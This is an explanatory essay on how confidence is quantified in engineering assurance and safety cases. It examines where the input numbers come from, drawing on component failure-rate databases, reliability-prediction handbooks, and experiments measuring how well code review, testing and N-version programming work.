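# Source data and expert judgement behind confidence figures in assurance cases

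## Assurance cases and the numbers that confidence methods ask for

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has a required property. Engineers usually call it a safety case when that property is safety. *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence* (Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, 2012) compares an assurance case to a case in court. Test results and analyses correspond to fingerprints and witnesses, and the written argument corresponds to the attorney's explanation of why the evidence supports the claim.

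*An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016), a review from NASA's Langley Research Center, traces safety cases to a British committee of the 1970s. The committee observed that detailed safety rules had not made workplaces safe, because companies complied without thinking and many rules were out of date by the time they took effect. Britain therefore began to require operators to assess their own risks and justify their own controls. Safety cases have since spread to offshore oil and gas, railways, defence, cars and some medical devices. In each of these fields, a regulator or customer must decide whether a long argument is strong enough to justify putting the system into service.

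### A small example

Suppose a system S has two known hazards, A and B. A hazard is a system state that can lead to an accident. The top claim of the case is "system S is safe", and two claims support it, "hazard A is eliminated" and "hazard B is eliminated". The engineers cite a formal proof and a set of test results for the claim about A, and a fault tree analysis, which works backwards from an accident to the combinations of faults that could cause it, for the claim about B. Goodenough and colleagues open with almost exactly this structure.

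The step from the two lower claims to the top one relies on a rule that engineers often leave unwritten: a system without hazards is safe. This rule supports the top claim only if A and B are the only hazards. The case therefore also needs a side-claim, a condition that must hold for the argument step to be sound. Here, the side-claim is "the hazard list is complete". An engineer who overlooks hazard C can have perfect evidence about A and B and still deploy a dangerous system. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, note that a side-claim is logically just another premise, but they draw it separately because such conditions are often the main source of remaining doubt.

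### Failure probability, confidence and the quality of the argument

If someone reports "99%" for system S, the figure could mean several things, and mixing them up causes a good deal of trouble.

A failure probability describes the system. One worked example in the NASA review contains the claim that a certain hazard has a probability below one in a million. That number is part of the claim, which is either true or false. Confidence is a separate number that expresses how strongly someone believes, or is entitled to believe, the claim. If a new design is superb but untested, its failure probability is tiny, but confidence in any claim about that probability should be modest. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish internal assessment, where the probability is part of the claim, from external assessment, where it measures belief in the claim.

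The quality of the argument is a separate matter. It depends on whether the premises, if true, would establish the conclusion, and whether anyone has looked hard for reasons to doubt it. In Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's approach to building assurance cases, assessors calculate confidence only for arguments that have already passed this check. Most other methods don't require the check first, so a single number has to cover both the quality of the argument and the degree of confidence.

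Goodenough and colleagues ask whether "confidence" measures how likely a claim is to be true or how justified we are in believing it, and they illustrate the difference with a program made of four blocks of code. If each block has a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing a gross error, the chance that the program contains none is 0.999⁴, or about 0.996, before any testing. Whether 0.996 should be called confidence depends partly on how the word is defined, but a regulator would still want to know where the one-in-a-thousand figure came from.

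### Three kinds of input

Methods that calculate confidence start from figures that somebody has to supply, and these are of three kinds.

Confidence in evidence is the degree to which a piece of evidence supports the claim it is cited for. Bloomfield and Rushby write it as a conditional probability, P(useful claim | measured claim), which the assessor estimates. The "measured claim" states what the evidence is (the tests exercised a specified share of the code), and the "useful claim" states what it means for the case (the software contains no unreachable code). Each figure applies only to a particular pairing of evidence and claim, since the same test report may support one claim well and another badly. For this reason, Graydon and Holloway fault three of the methods they reviewed for having analysts rate evidence without reference to a claim.

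Inference strength is the probability that the conclusion of an argument step is true, given that its premises are true. For the top step of the example, it is arguably 100%, since a system with no hazards left seems safe by definition. Inferences lower down are rarely so certain. In one of Bloomfield and Rushby's illustrations, an assessor has confidence of 0.8 in the supporting claim, 0.95 in the inference and 0.9 in the side-claim. Multiplying the three gives a confidence of 0.684 in the conclusion.

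Weights express how much one premise counts relative to the others. If an accident from hazard A would be much worse or much more likely than one from hazard B, doubt about A should matter more.

### How the methods use them

The twelve proposals that Graydon and Holloway reviewed fall into three families, and five of them use Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a graph of uncertain variables, with arrows linking those that depend on each other. The analyst supplies a probability for each variable at the bottom and, for each variable above, a table or formula giving its probability under every combination of the variables it depends on. The strength of each inference is set implicitly in those tables. Zhao, Zhang, Lu and Zeng, whose 2012 proposal is among the five, applied their network to the argument about hazards A and B. They assigned 90% to the claim that both hazards had been eliminated,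 85% to the completeness of the hazard identification and 100% to the rule that a system without hazards is safe, and the network returned 89% for "system S is safe". They described one of the tables behind that result as "very arbitrary" and added that in practice experts and stakeholders should discuss it. Bloomfield and Rushby multiply the same 90% and 85% and get 76.5%. The way a method combines its inputs can therefore change the result by about 13 percentage points even when the inputs are the same.

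Six more proposals use Dempster–Shafer theory or one of its relatives. The analyst divides each judgement into belief, disbelief and an uncommitted remainder, so that "I have seen little evidence" is recorded differently from "the evidence is bad". In an example from Ayoub and colleagues, which Graydon and Holloway rework, a fault tree analysis is rated 0.7 for belief, 0.1 for disbelief and 0.2 uncommitted, and test results are rated 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. To combine them, the analyst adds the products in which both sources favour the claim or one favours it while the other is uncommitted (0.35 + 0.21 + 0.10 = 0.66), then divides the sum by one minus the products in which the sources conflict (1 − 0.19 = 0.81). The combined belief is 0.815, higher than for either source alone, with 0.111 disbelief and 0.074 uncommitted. The rule assumes that the two sources are independent.

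The last proposal, by Yamamoto, takes a weighted average of ratings that run from −2, "strongly unsatisfied", to 2, "strongly satisfied". Several of the other methods also use weighted averages. Bloomfield and Rushby use one for arguments that divide the risk among hazards. In an example with seven inputs, all of them estimates, an assessor assigns 60% of the risk to one hazard alone, 30% to another alone and 10% to everything else, and has confidence of 90%, 95% and 80% in the matching claims. The weighted sum is 90.5%, and 99% confidence in the side-claim lowers it to 89.6%.

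Seven is a small number for this field. *Certus* (2025), which proposes a language in which analysts write their own rules for combining confidence, says that a user of the Dempster–Shafer method must enter four values for every leaf of the argument and at least three for every argument step. The example about system S, with three items of evidence and three steps, would therefore need at least 21 numbers, not counting the side-claim. Graydon and Holloway estimate that a full-sized argument might contain thousands of evidence citations and reasoning steps. In *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases*, Diemert and Weber (2026) model the effort that three of the methods require, because earlier work had found that extra effort keeps practitioners from adopting such methods.

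### The 2016 review

Graydon and Holloway asked whether anyone should rely on such calculations when deciding to put a critical system into service. They found twelve proposals in fifteen papers by searching the web and the main engineering libraries, setting up alerts, following chains of references and reading the work of selected researchers. They say that this was not a systematic survey. They wanted to include as many proposals as they could find and were not counting studies for and against a hypothesis, for which a biased sample would have been most damaging.

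They asked what each proposal's authors expected the method to achieve and what evidence those authors offered. They then reproduced the proposal's worked example where they could and changed it as little as possible, looking for a case where the method gives an implausible answer. They found such a case for nine of the twelve proposals. Only two proposals included any empirical assessment, one an experiment with students and the other a survey of safety experts.

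The review raises the objection about source data in a single paragraph, in a list of further issues. The objection is independent of the counterexamples, since a method could handle all of them correctly and still lack reliable figures to work on. The review's appendices show that most proposers gave little guidance on obtaining these figures. Guiochet, Hoang and Kaâniche make confidence in a conclusion depend on a factor for the strength of the inference, but do not explain how to obtain that factor. The manual of the SERENE project, a 1999 guide to modelling safety with Bayesian networks, does not specify where the analyst should find the probabilities. In every example that included weights for an argument over hazards, the weights were equal, as though all hazards were equally dangerous.

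Zeng, Lu and Zhong went further than most by recommending specific procedures for getting numbers from people. They recommend the Delphi method, in which a panel of experts answers questions over several rounds, for judgements about evidence, and the Analytic Hierarchy Process, which derives weights from pairwise comparisons. Using these procedures does not show that the resulting numbers are right. Denney, Pai and Habli concede part of the difficulty, writing that quantifying confidence "is problematic" where only subjective judgement is available.

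### The source-data objection

Set out as premises, Graydon and Holloway's objection runs as follows.

1. A calculated confidence figure is trustworthy only if the figures that went into it are trustworthy.
2. For the reliability of components, surveys in certain industries have established baselines, that is, figures measured on a defined population of past cases.
3. For safety techniques such as testing, proof and hazard analysis, comparable baselines are not generally available.
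4. Trustworthy figures for the strength of inference rules are not generally available either.
5. Many of the proposals turn to expert judgement for confidence figures and weights, and none of the papers provides or cites substantial evidence that the resulting figures are trustworthy enough.

Therefore nobody has identified a trustworthy source for the inputs, and nobody has shown that the calculated confidence is trustworthy.

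The conclusion doesn't depend on the remark about components, which illustrates what a good source looks like. The claims about techniques and inference rules are qualified with "generally", so a solid dataset on one kind of code review would be an exception to them and would hardly refute them. The premise about experts covers only what the reviewed papers contained. Experts might still estimate these things well, and somebody might be able to prove it, perhaps with evidence from another field.

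A proponent might most want to soften the opening premise. Rough inputs may be good enough if changing them barely affects the result, or if the decision would be the same across a wide range of results. Graydon and Holloway require inputs to be "sufficiently" trustworthy but do not say how trustworthy that is. They could not easily have done so, because almost none of the proposals specifies what level of calculated confidence would justify fielding a system.

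Graydon and Holloway argue that whoever proposes a method for deciding which critical systems to deploy has to show that it works, and that a plausible worked example does not show this. They accept that the methods might have value, and they do not dispute the underlying probability theories. Their objection does not show that any particular confidence figure is wrong, because an untested method may still give accurate figures.

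A proponent can answer that regulators have to judge confidence somehow, and that words are no better tested than numbers. Graydon and Holloway reply that numbers of unknown quality may be riskier than words because people tend to trust their precision. Bloomfield and Rushby are less worried, and point out that the people deciding on the Bay of Pigs invasion understood the phrase "fair chance" in different ways, with disastrous results. They also grant that before the Challenger accident, managers relied on quantitative risk estimates while engineers had serious qualitative concerns about the shuttle's seals. Vague words and unfounded numbers have both done harm, but neither episode shows an analyst where to get the inputs.

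*Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) adds another method built on belief, disbelief and uncertainty, and *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) extends the debate to cases for the most advanced AI models. *Certus* still lists the lack of empirical evidence that methods produce trustworthy results among the likely reasons practitioners have not adopted them. Bloomfield and Rushby argue in detail that Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples do not affect their own method. But the probability that links evidence to claim in their formula still, in their words, "must be estimated by the assessors" or by other subject matter experts.

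## Component failure rates as an example of a measured baseline

Graydon and Holloway cite OREDA, the Offshore and Onshore Reliability Data project, for their remark about component baselines. Oil companies began pooling records of their equipment failures through the project in 1981. Most of the objection would disappear if a confidence method could draw on data like these for every input.

A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the time the equipment ran or by the number of attempted starts. Whether it can serve as a baseline depends on how people collected the two numbers. They have to define the population, so that later users know which equipment the rate describes, and record the exposure, including the hours without a failure. A failure has to be an event that two people would count the same way, and it has to recur often enough for the count to be statistically meaningful.

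### What the databases record

OREDA collects data in campaigns that usually last three years. Member companies gather and check their own records, and a project manager checks them again before adding them to an anonymised database. OREDA (2018) calls a failure critical if the equipment loses its function immediately and completely, degraded if it still works but less well, and incipient if an imperfection has no immediate effect. A shutdown does not count as a failure unless somebody recorded maintenance work, which leaves much less room to dispute what counts as a failure.

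By one published count, OREDA held 39,000 failure records and 73,000 maintenance records for 17,000 pieces of equipment on 278 installations. *DNV GL makes online available 40 yrs of offshore and onshore reliability* (Tayal, 2020) reported slightly larger totals, including 43,000 failure records. The numbers are much smaller for any one type of machine. The 2009 OREDA handbook covers 212 pumps, 131 compressors and 10 turboexpanders, and the data on all 131 compressors date from the 1990s.

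According to OREDA (2015), data on topside equipment, which sits on the platform rather than the seabed, typically cover two to four years of operation and usually leave out early-life failures. The resulting rates describe equipment that is past its early-life period, so they would be a poor guide to the first months of a new platform.

Nuclear power has a comparable source with public counts. *Industry-Average Performance for Components and Initiating Events at U.S. Commercial Nuclear Power Plants* (Eide, Wierman and colleagues, 2007) provides the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission with failure rates of the kind it uses in its risk models of operating plants. The latest update, by Ma, Wierman and Kvarfordt (2021), mostly uses data from 2006 to 2020. It covers, for example, 234 emergency diesel generators, which supply power when a plant loses its outside connection. The generators failed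 to start in 136 of 61,363 attempts, or about 2.2 per thousand.

Such a baseline needs continuing maintenance. Staff at Idaho National Laboratory recode most of the failure reports and remove or correct suspect figures for starts and running hours. The laboratory's *Industry Average Parameter Estimates* explains that performance has generally improved since the 1980s. Old data therefore give a misleading picture of present equipment, but a short window contains too few failures, so the laboratory settled on the latest 15 years. For relief valves, Ma and colleagues dropped test results and counted only real demands, because these better represent how the valves perform in place. In 2020 an owners' group raised concerns about the data, which it could not have done for a figure that an expert had simply supplied, and the commission's staff accepted some of the concerns and made changes.

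### From a count to a rate

Suppose a fleet of similar valves has run for a total of 2 million hours, and 4 valves have failed. The estimated rate is 2 failures per million hours. A second fleet with the same underlying rate and operating hours might easily have had 2 failures or 6, so the estimate needs an interval around it.

If failures occur independently and at a constant rate, the count follows a Poisson distribution. When the expected number of failures is μ, the probability of seeing exactly k of them is e^(−μ) μ^k / k!. To get a 90% interval, the analyst looks for two values of μ:

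- The upper limit is the value at which 4 or fewer failures would have only a 5% chance. That is 9.15.
- The lower limit is the value at which 4 or more failures would have only a 5% chance. That is 1.37.

Dividing both by 2 million hours gives an interval from about 0.7 to 4.6 failures per million hours. The upper limit is nearly seven times the lower one. If the estimated rate stays the same while the data accumulate, the interval narrows like this:

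| Failures | Hours of operation | Estimate per million hours | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 million | 2 | 0.1 to 9.5 |
| 4 | 2 million | 2 | 0.7 to 4.6 |
| 40 | 20 million | 2 | 1.5 to 2.6 |
| 400 | 200 million | 2 | 1.8 to 2.2 |

The relative width of the confidence interval is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of failures. This is a problem for safety work because the most reliable components produce the fewest failures. If a fleet has no failures in 2 million hours, the data support only an upper limit on the failure rate, about 1.5 per million hours at 95% confidence.

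In the nuclear data, too, intervals are proportionally wider when fewer failures were recorded. Check valves, which let fluid through in one direction only, had 58 small internal leaks in 807 million hours, and the ratio of the upper to the lower end of the 90% interval is about 1.5. Motor-operated valves in one cooling system moved without a command 4 times in 184 million hours, and the ratio is about 5. Check valves never moved without a command in their 807 million hours, and the ratio is close to 1,000. For these rows, Ma and colleagues use a Bayesian calculation that in effect adds half a failure to each count, so even a count of zero gives a usable rate.

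The rows for the rarest events, ruptured valves and pumps, give no failure counts and refer back to the 2007 report. For one type of valve or pump after another, the average rupture rate is 2% of the rate for small internal leaks or 7% of the rate for small external leaks. The analysts have evidently multiplied a measured rate by a fixed fraction. This may well be reasonable, but the rate for the most dangerous event then rests on a ratio that could be wrong even if the leak data are good. The stated intervals are suitably wide. For external rupture of a check valve, the upper end is more than 40,000 times the lower.

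### Spread between sites

The Poisson interval accounts for chance variation in the number of failures, but not for the possibility that one plant's pumps are less reliable than another's.

Where the data permitted, Ma and colleagues therefore fitted a distribution to the rates at individual plants. For diesel generators failing to start, 90% of that distribution lies between 1.5 and 3.0 failures per thousand attempts. Plants are much alike in this respect, so an assessor could use the industry average without much worry.

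After their first hour of running, standby motor-driven pumps failed 92 times in 19.2 million hours. Pooling all the plants gives 4.8 failures per million hours, with a Poisson interval of about 4.0 to 5.7. The plant-level distribution is much wider, from 0.036 to 31 per million hours, a range of nearly 900 to one. Applying the pooled interval to a particular plant would greatly overstate how precisely its failure rate is known.

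A large count can also come from very few machines. Two hydroelectric generators together failed to start 6 times in 6,362 attempts, which gives a reasonably narrow interval of roughly 0.5 to 1.8 failures per thousand attempts. With only two generators in the sample, this is weak evidence of how often another one would fail to start.

### When engineers predict the rate instead

Often nobody has counted failures of the part in question, because the part is new. Electronics engineers have long dealt with this by calculating a rate from a handbook, most famously MIL-HDBK-217, which the US military first used for vacuum tubes and last revised in 1995. For a bipolar transistor the calculation is

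λp = λb × πT × πR × πS × πQ × πE

where λb is a base failure rate and the other terms adjust it for temperature, power rating, voltage stress, quality and environment. The compilers obtained the base rates and factors by fitting curves to field data. Data were scarce enough that they kept incomplete records and could treat "missing" as a category of its own.

*Critique of MIL-HDBK-217* (Peter, Das and Pecht, 2015), an appendix to a US National Academies report on defence reliability, rejects the handbook's whole approach. The three University of Maryland researchers argue that failure rates are not constant, because manufacturing defects show up early and wear shows up late. When test data did not fit the constant-rate model, its defenders tended to make marginal adjustments to it. The automotive version eventually allowed for an "infant mortality" period of 100,000 hours, which is more than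 eleven years.

Critics also argue that a handbook cannot keep up with electronics. An early model for memory chips gave an average time between failures of 13 seconds when engineers extended it from 4K to 64K chips. Chip features measured about 500 nanometres when the 1995 edition appeared, and 22 nanometres in commercial chips by the time of the critique. That edition omits several kinds of component now in common use.

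The comparisons of predicted and observed reliability are the most useful part of the critique. They use mean time between failures, which is one divided by the failure rate. For fourteen commercial and avionics products, the ratio of measured to predicted time ranged from 0.54 to 12.2, and twelve of the fourteen did better than predicted. (For the computer parts among them, the appendix is inconsistent: its text has them doing worse than predicted. The direction of those errors is therefore uncertain.)

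Predictions for defence systems mostly erred in the other direction. For *Reliability Predictions*, Jais, Werner and Das (2013) asked agencies across the US Department of Defense for predicted and demonstrated figures, and kept only the predictions based entirely on the handbook or its descendants. The predicted time exceeded the demonstrated time by factors from 1.2 to 218.

Part of this gap arises because the handbook covers only parts, while the demonstrated figure includes failures of every kind. Two surveys that Peter and colleagues cite attribute only 22% and 16% of failures in electronic systems to parts. Even if the handbook's rates for parts were perfect, the predicted time would be 4.5 to 6 times too long for the whole system. For this mismatch alone to explain a factor of 218, parts would have to cause less than half a percent of failures. That is possible, since one 1990 analysis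 of avionics found their share almost negligible, but errors in the part rates are at least as likely a cause.

Defenders of the handbook have conceded that it predicts field reliability poorly in absolute terms, which would leave ranking competing designs as its remaining use. A 1987 test of military radios from nine vendors gives some idea of how well it ranks them. Vendor E predicted 2,000 hours between failures and achieved 51, while vendor F predicted 2,304 and achieved 6,903. Across all nine, the rank correlation between predicted and achieved hours is about 0.54, which is too weak to distinguish from chance with so few vendors. Jais and colleagues also found that handbook predictions could not support comparisons between systems.

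These critics are not neutral. Das is an author of both papers, and the Maryland group favours a rival approach, called physics of failure, in which engineers model how each mechanism, such as fatigue in solder, wears a part out. Peter and colleagues acknowledge that this approach requires detailed knowledge of how people will use the equipment and can make it hard to combine many mechanisms into one figure for a complex system. Even so, the measured discrepancies are too large for partisanship to explain. The US Army has barred the handbook from its solicitations, although 80% of respondents to a 2008 survey still used it. The Aerospace Corporation's *Reliability Guidelines on Failure Rates for Space Electrical, Electromechanical, and Electronic (EEE)* (2025) still compares it with modernised predictions.

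Newer methods reintroduce personal judgement. FIDES, a French method, takes more account of operating conditions and includes an audit of the manufacturer. But in the thesis *Assessment of FIDES Reliability Prediction Methodology*, Gaonkar (2021) concludes that FIDES predictions are not reproducible, because the choice of subjective factors depends on who makes the prediction. The complaint about confidence figures in assurance cases is very similar.

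Components are therefore well supplied with failure data only in some industries, where equipment changes slowly and somebody keeps paying for the records. Graydon and Holloway say only that baselines exist in "certain industries", and the oil and nuclear data support them. The handbook's record shows what happens when people apply counts to parts and conditions that nobody counted, and it doesn't discredit counting itself. Counting has also become patchier. The textbook *Reliability, Maintainability and Risk* places its peak in the 1980s and notes that most published sources had not been updated since the 1990s.

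### Random and systematic failure

*Reliability, Maintainability and Risk* explains that, unless a source specifies otherwise, its failure data refer to random failures, which occur at a constant rate. Nobody can foresee exactly when a particular bearing will wear out or a contact will corrode, but a thousand similar bearings will fail in fairly stable numbers. A systematic failure comes from a mistake in specification, design or software. If a controller's software mishandles a certain sequence of inputs, every copy will do so whenever that sequence occurs.

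Such mistakes don't fit the four conditions for a baseline. A thousand copies of the controller all share the same mistake, so adding copies doesn't provide independent repetition. Exposure in hours means little if the dangerous sequence arises daily at one site and never at another. Engineers normally correct the mistake once they find it, so the old count then describes a product that no longer exists, and the next controller will have different mistakes.

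OREDA classifies a failure mode by its observed effect, so a pump that stops because of a badly designed seal can be counted with one that stops because of wear. Field rates therefore include some of the design mistakes of past equipment, but they cannot be used to predict a new mistake in a new design. Testing and review are the usual defences against new mistakes, and an assessor would need figures for how well they work.

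### From a component to a system

A good failure count can produce a real confidence figure, with a clearer origin than most figures in an assurance case. For the valves that failed 4 times in 2 million hours, the same Bayesian calculation that the nuclear analysts use gives about 98% confidence in the claim "valves in this fleet fail less than 5 times per million hours".

But an assurance case needs a claim about the valve in the new system, so the assessor has to add a side-claim that the new valve will behave like those in the fleet, under similar loads and with similar maintenance. The 4 failures provide no evidence for this side-claim. If the assessor gives it 80% confidence and, like Bloomfield and Rushby, multiplies that by the confidence in the fleet's failure rate, the overall confidence falls below 80%. The 80% is the lower of the two figures and has no data behind it. Collecting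 ten times as many hours on the old fleet would barely change the result.

Combining components adds further assumptions. Suppose a plant has two diesel generators and needs only one, and each fails to start 2.2 times per thousand attempts. If the failures are independent, both fail together about 5 times per million. If 5% of each generator's failures come from a cause that disables both, such as contaminated fuel from a shared supply, the figure rises to about 115 per million, more than twenty times as high. Both calculations use the same well-measured rate. The claim "the plant will have emergency power" also depends on the switchgear and on the logic that sends the start signal. A mistake in that logic could leave both generators idle in an emergency, even if neither had ever failed a start test.

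## How far the effectiveness of safety techniques has been measured

An assessor needs to know how much confidence a favourable test or review result should add to the claim it supports. That depends on how often the technique gives such a result when the claim is true and how often it does so when the claim is false.

### Two pass rates

Call a system sound if the claim about it is true and flawed if the claim is false, and call a favourable result a pass. The likelihood ratio compares the two pass rates:

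likelihood ratio = P(pass | sound) / P(pass | flawed)

By Bayes' theorem, a pass multiplies the odds on the claim by this ratio. (Odds are the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a confidence of 0.5 means odds of 1.) Suppose an assessor starts with a confidence of 0.5, and a sound system has a 0.99 chance of passing. If 5% of flawed systems pass as well, the ratio is 0.99/0.05 = 19.8. Odds of 19.8 to 1 correspond to a confidence of 19.8/20.8, or about 0.95. The figure drops quickly as more flawed systems slip through:

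| Flawed systems that pass | Likelihood ratio | Good's measure | Confidence after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19.8 | 1.30 | 0.95 |
| 20% | 4.95 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| 50% | 1.98 | 0.30 | 0.66 |

Good's measure, named after the statistician I. J. Good, is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio (to base 10 in the table). It is zero when sound and flawed systems pass equally often, because a pass then gives no evidence either way. The assessor can add the measures for independent pieces of evidence.

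Bloomfield and Rushby use measures of this kind to check whether evidence discriminates between a true claim and a false one. Their confidence calculation still uses the assessor's direct estimate, which combines the power of the technique with what the assessor believed beforehand. With a likelihood ratio of 4.95, a pass raises confidence from 0.5 to 0.83, but from 0.1 to only 0.35. The combined estimate applies only to one case and one assessor, whereas a measured likelihood ratio could in principle be used in many assurance cases, much as a failure rate is.

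The pass rate for sound systems affects confidence much less than the pass rate for flawed ones. Even if sound systems passed only 90% of the time, a 5% pass rate for flawed systems would still give a confidence of about 0.95. The rate for flawed systems is also harder to measure, because researchers need a collection of systems they know to be flawed, with flaws like those that escape detection in practice. Developers repair systems that fail their checks, so the flawed versions are lost. If a flawed system passes and its flaw never shows, people count it as sound. Experimenters therefore plant faults in programs, preserve faults that developers made, or run programs enough times to reveal hidden faults.

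### Reading and testing code

In *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies*, Basili and Selby (1985) asked 74 people to look for faults in four small programs. Thirty-two were professional programmers from NASA and Computer Sciences Corporation, with an average of ten years' experience, and the other 42 were advanced students.

One experiment compared three techniques. In code reading, a person works out what each piece of the program does, combines the pieces into a description of the whole, and compares that with the specification. In functional testing, the tester chooses inputs based on the specification and runs the program on them. In structural testing, the tester chooses inputs based on the code, aiming to execute every statement at least once. Every participant used each technique once, each time on a different program, so an unusually good tester could not skew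 the results.

The four programs contained 34 faults. The original developers had made all the faults in two of the programs, and the experimenters had added some in the other two. On average, participants found 50% of the faults in a program, and individual results ranged from none to all. The professionals also averaged 50%.

Among the professionals, code reading did best. The reported differences imply that readers found about 60% of the faults, functional testers 50% and structural testers 39%. But detection rates varied more between programs than between techniques. The professionals found about 75% of the faults in a set of list-processing routines, 47% in a text formatter and 28% in a database program. An assessor who wanted a detection rate for code review would therefore first have to decide which of these programs the new system resembles.

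Even the ranking of the techniques varies. In one group of students, reading and functional testing did equally well and both did better than structural testing, but in the other group the techniques did not differ significantly. Lott and Rombach later surveyed four experiments that compared reading with testing. When inexperienced programmers repeated the comparison on small C programs, all three techniques revealed failures about equally well.

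Basili and Selby also recorded every input that the testers ran. On average, the inputs made 68% of the faults visible in the program's output, and the testers noticed 70% of those. The professionals' tests executed 97% of the statements on average, but statement coverage did not correlate with the number of faults found. This is a problem for assurance cases, which often cite coverage as evidence.

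The professionals believed they had found 75% of the faults, but they had actually found about 50%. Code readers' estimates followed their actual results fairly closely, while functional testers' estimates had no correlation with their results.

These are miss rates for individual faults, but an assessor needs the pass rate for flawed programs. Suppose a check has a 50% chance of finding each fault, independently of the others. A program with one fault then passes half the time, one with two faults a quarter of the time, and one with five about 3% of the time. By the end of development a program should have few faults left, and these will be the ones that earlier checks missed. The low end of this range of pass rates is therefore hard to justify for a final review. The experiment also can't supply the pass rate for sound programs, because all four programs contained faults.

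### Programs written independently

Some critical systems use N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs from the same specification and the system runs them all and takes a majority vote on the output. Airbus used two separately written programs to control the slats and flaps of the A310, and the system disconnected if they disagreed. As with the paired diesel generators, the benefit depends heavily on whether the programs fail independently.

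Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared their answers with those of a reference program that had been through several million tests.

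Individually, the programs were very good. Six never failed, and the worst failed on slightly less than 1% of the cases. If their failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 126 of the million cases. They actually failed together on 1,255, about ten times as many, and on two cases eight programs failed at once. A shared university doesn't explain the joint failures, since one program from Virginia failed 323 times and a program from California failed on every one of the same inputs.

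Some of the shared mistakes were ordinary. The specification required programs to detect whether three points lie on a straight line, which happens when the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the second case. Roughly half the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people working separately make mistakes in the same places. They also suggest that testing may remove the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones.

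Extra versions can still be useful, as Knight and Leveson point out. Their 27 programs failed on about 700 cases per million on average. Based on their published counts, if three of the programs, chosen at random, voted on each case, at least two would fail together on about 37 cases per million, a 19-fold improvement. An analyst who assumed that the programs failed independently would have predicted about 1 case per million, understating the failure rate by a factor of more than thirty.

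Supporters of N-version programming criticized Knight and Leveson's experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, the two researchers answered that critics had misdescribed it. The result applies to one problem, as they had said from the start, so a different problem might give a larger or smaller excess of shared failures. It still shows that nobody can assume versions fail independently. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, add that experiments cannot establish independence at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical software needs. The question has become practical again because, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), language models have made extra versions cheap to produce, and people have started to experiment with large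 numbers of them.

The experiment also gives unusually direct evidence of how often faulty programs pass tests. All 27 programs had passed their 200 acceptance tests, and 21 of them later failed at least once. Based on their measured failure rates, these 21 programs would have passed another 200 tests of the same kind 88% of the time on average. A second clean run therefore has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.14 for the claim "this program has no faults", enough to raise a confidence of 0.5 to 0.53.

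The same test gives strong evidence for a more modest claim, such as a failure rate below 5%. A program that fails on 5% of inputs has about one chance in 28,500 of passing all 200 random tests, and a program that fails more often is even less likely to pass. However, the claims near the top of a safety case tend to be more demanding.

### From small programs to whole systems

Basili and Selby's programs had 145 to 365 lines, and Knight and Leveson's had 327 to 1,004. Real-time systems may have millions of lines, and many of their faults arise at the interfaces between components. Knight and Leveson reply that projects would duplicate only their most critical functions, which may well be small. They also argue that their tests were demanding because each case represented an unusual radar event, and if such events occurred every ten minutes, a million of them would take about twenty years.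 This is a fair defence of the experiment as a test of independence, but an assessor still couldn't apply the tenfold excess to a railway signalling system.

The use of students in these experiments should concern an assessor less than the spread of results within each group. Basili and Selby's professionals found no larger a share of the faults than the students in their first group did, although the two groups did not work on exactly the same programs. In the other experiment, the most experienced real-time programmer made several mistakes that other participants also made. But some professionals found every fault in a program while others found none, so a figure for "code reading" partly reflects who did the reading. A safety case that cites a review would also need evidence about the reviewers.

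Planted faults tend to differ from the faults that endanger a finished system, which have already gone undetected by a compiler, several rounds of testing and perhaps an independent review. Experimenters choose faults that they can describe and that participants have some hope of finding in a short experiment. Even genuine faults are less realistic when experimenters collect them during development and reinsert them, because later checks would have caught many of them.

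Both experiments also assumed the specification was correct. Basili and Selby excluded faults in requirements, and Knight and Leveson used a specification that had been debugged in an earlier experiment. But a program that meets its specification can still confuse a flight crew, and Graydon and Holloway, in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, cite some evidence that mistakes in requirements are a bigger problem than mistakes in implementing them.

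Hazard analysis is meant to prevent this kind of mistake, but it is even harder to measure how often it passes flawed systems. A hazard list is flawed if it is incomplete, and to know that, somebody has to know of a hazard it omits. One way round this is to have two teams analyse the same plant. If one team finds 20 hazards, the other finds 18, and 12 appear on both lists, the teams have found 26 between them. The second team caught 12 of the first team's 20, or 60%. If its 18 hazards are also 60% of all the hazards, the total is 30, and neither team has listed the remaining four.

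This estimate assumes that the teams miss hazards independently. If some hazards are hard for everybody to think of, as some parts of the radar problem were, the two lists will overlap more than they would if the misses were independent, and the estimate of what is missing will be too low. The method is therefore least reliable for hazards that are hard to think of, which are the ones an assessor most needs to know about.

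### Whether safety standards work

Most projects follow a standard that prescribes a collection of techniques, and the safety case cites conformance to the standard as evidence. If the likelihood ratio for conformance were known, assessors would not need figures for the separate techniques.

Strigini (2004), in *Formalism and judgement in assurance cases*, gives conformance to standards such as IEC 61508, which covers programmable safety systems in many industries, as an example of evidence that is clearly relevant but of unknown weight. He adds that an organisation that has spent a lot on collecting such evidence will naturally want it to count. Fenton and Neil (1998), in *A Strategy for Improving Safety Related Software Engineering Standards*, had already asked that assessors be able to determine objectively whether a developer has complied at all. Otherwise, two assessors may disagree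 about whether a system has passed.

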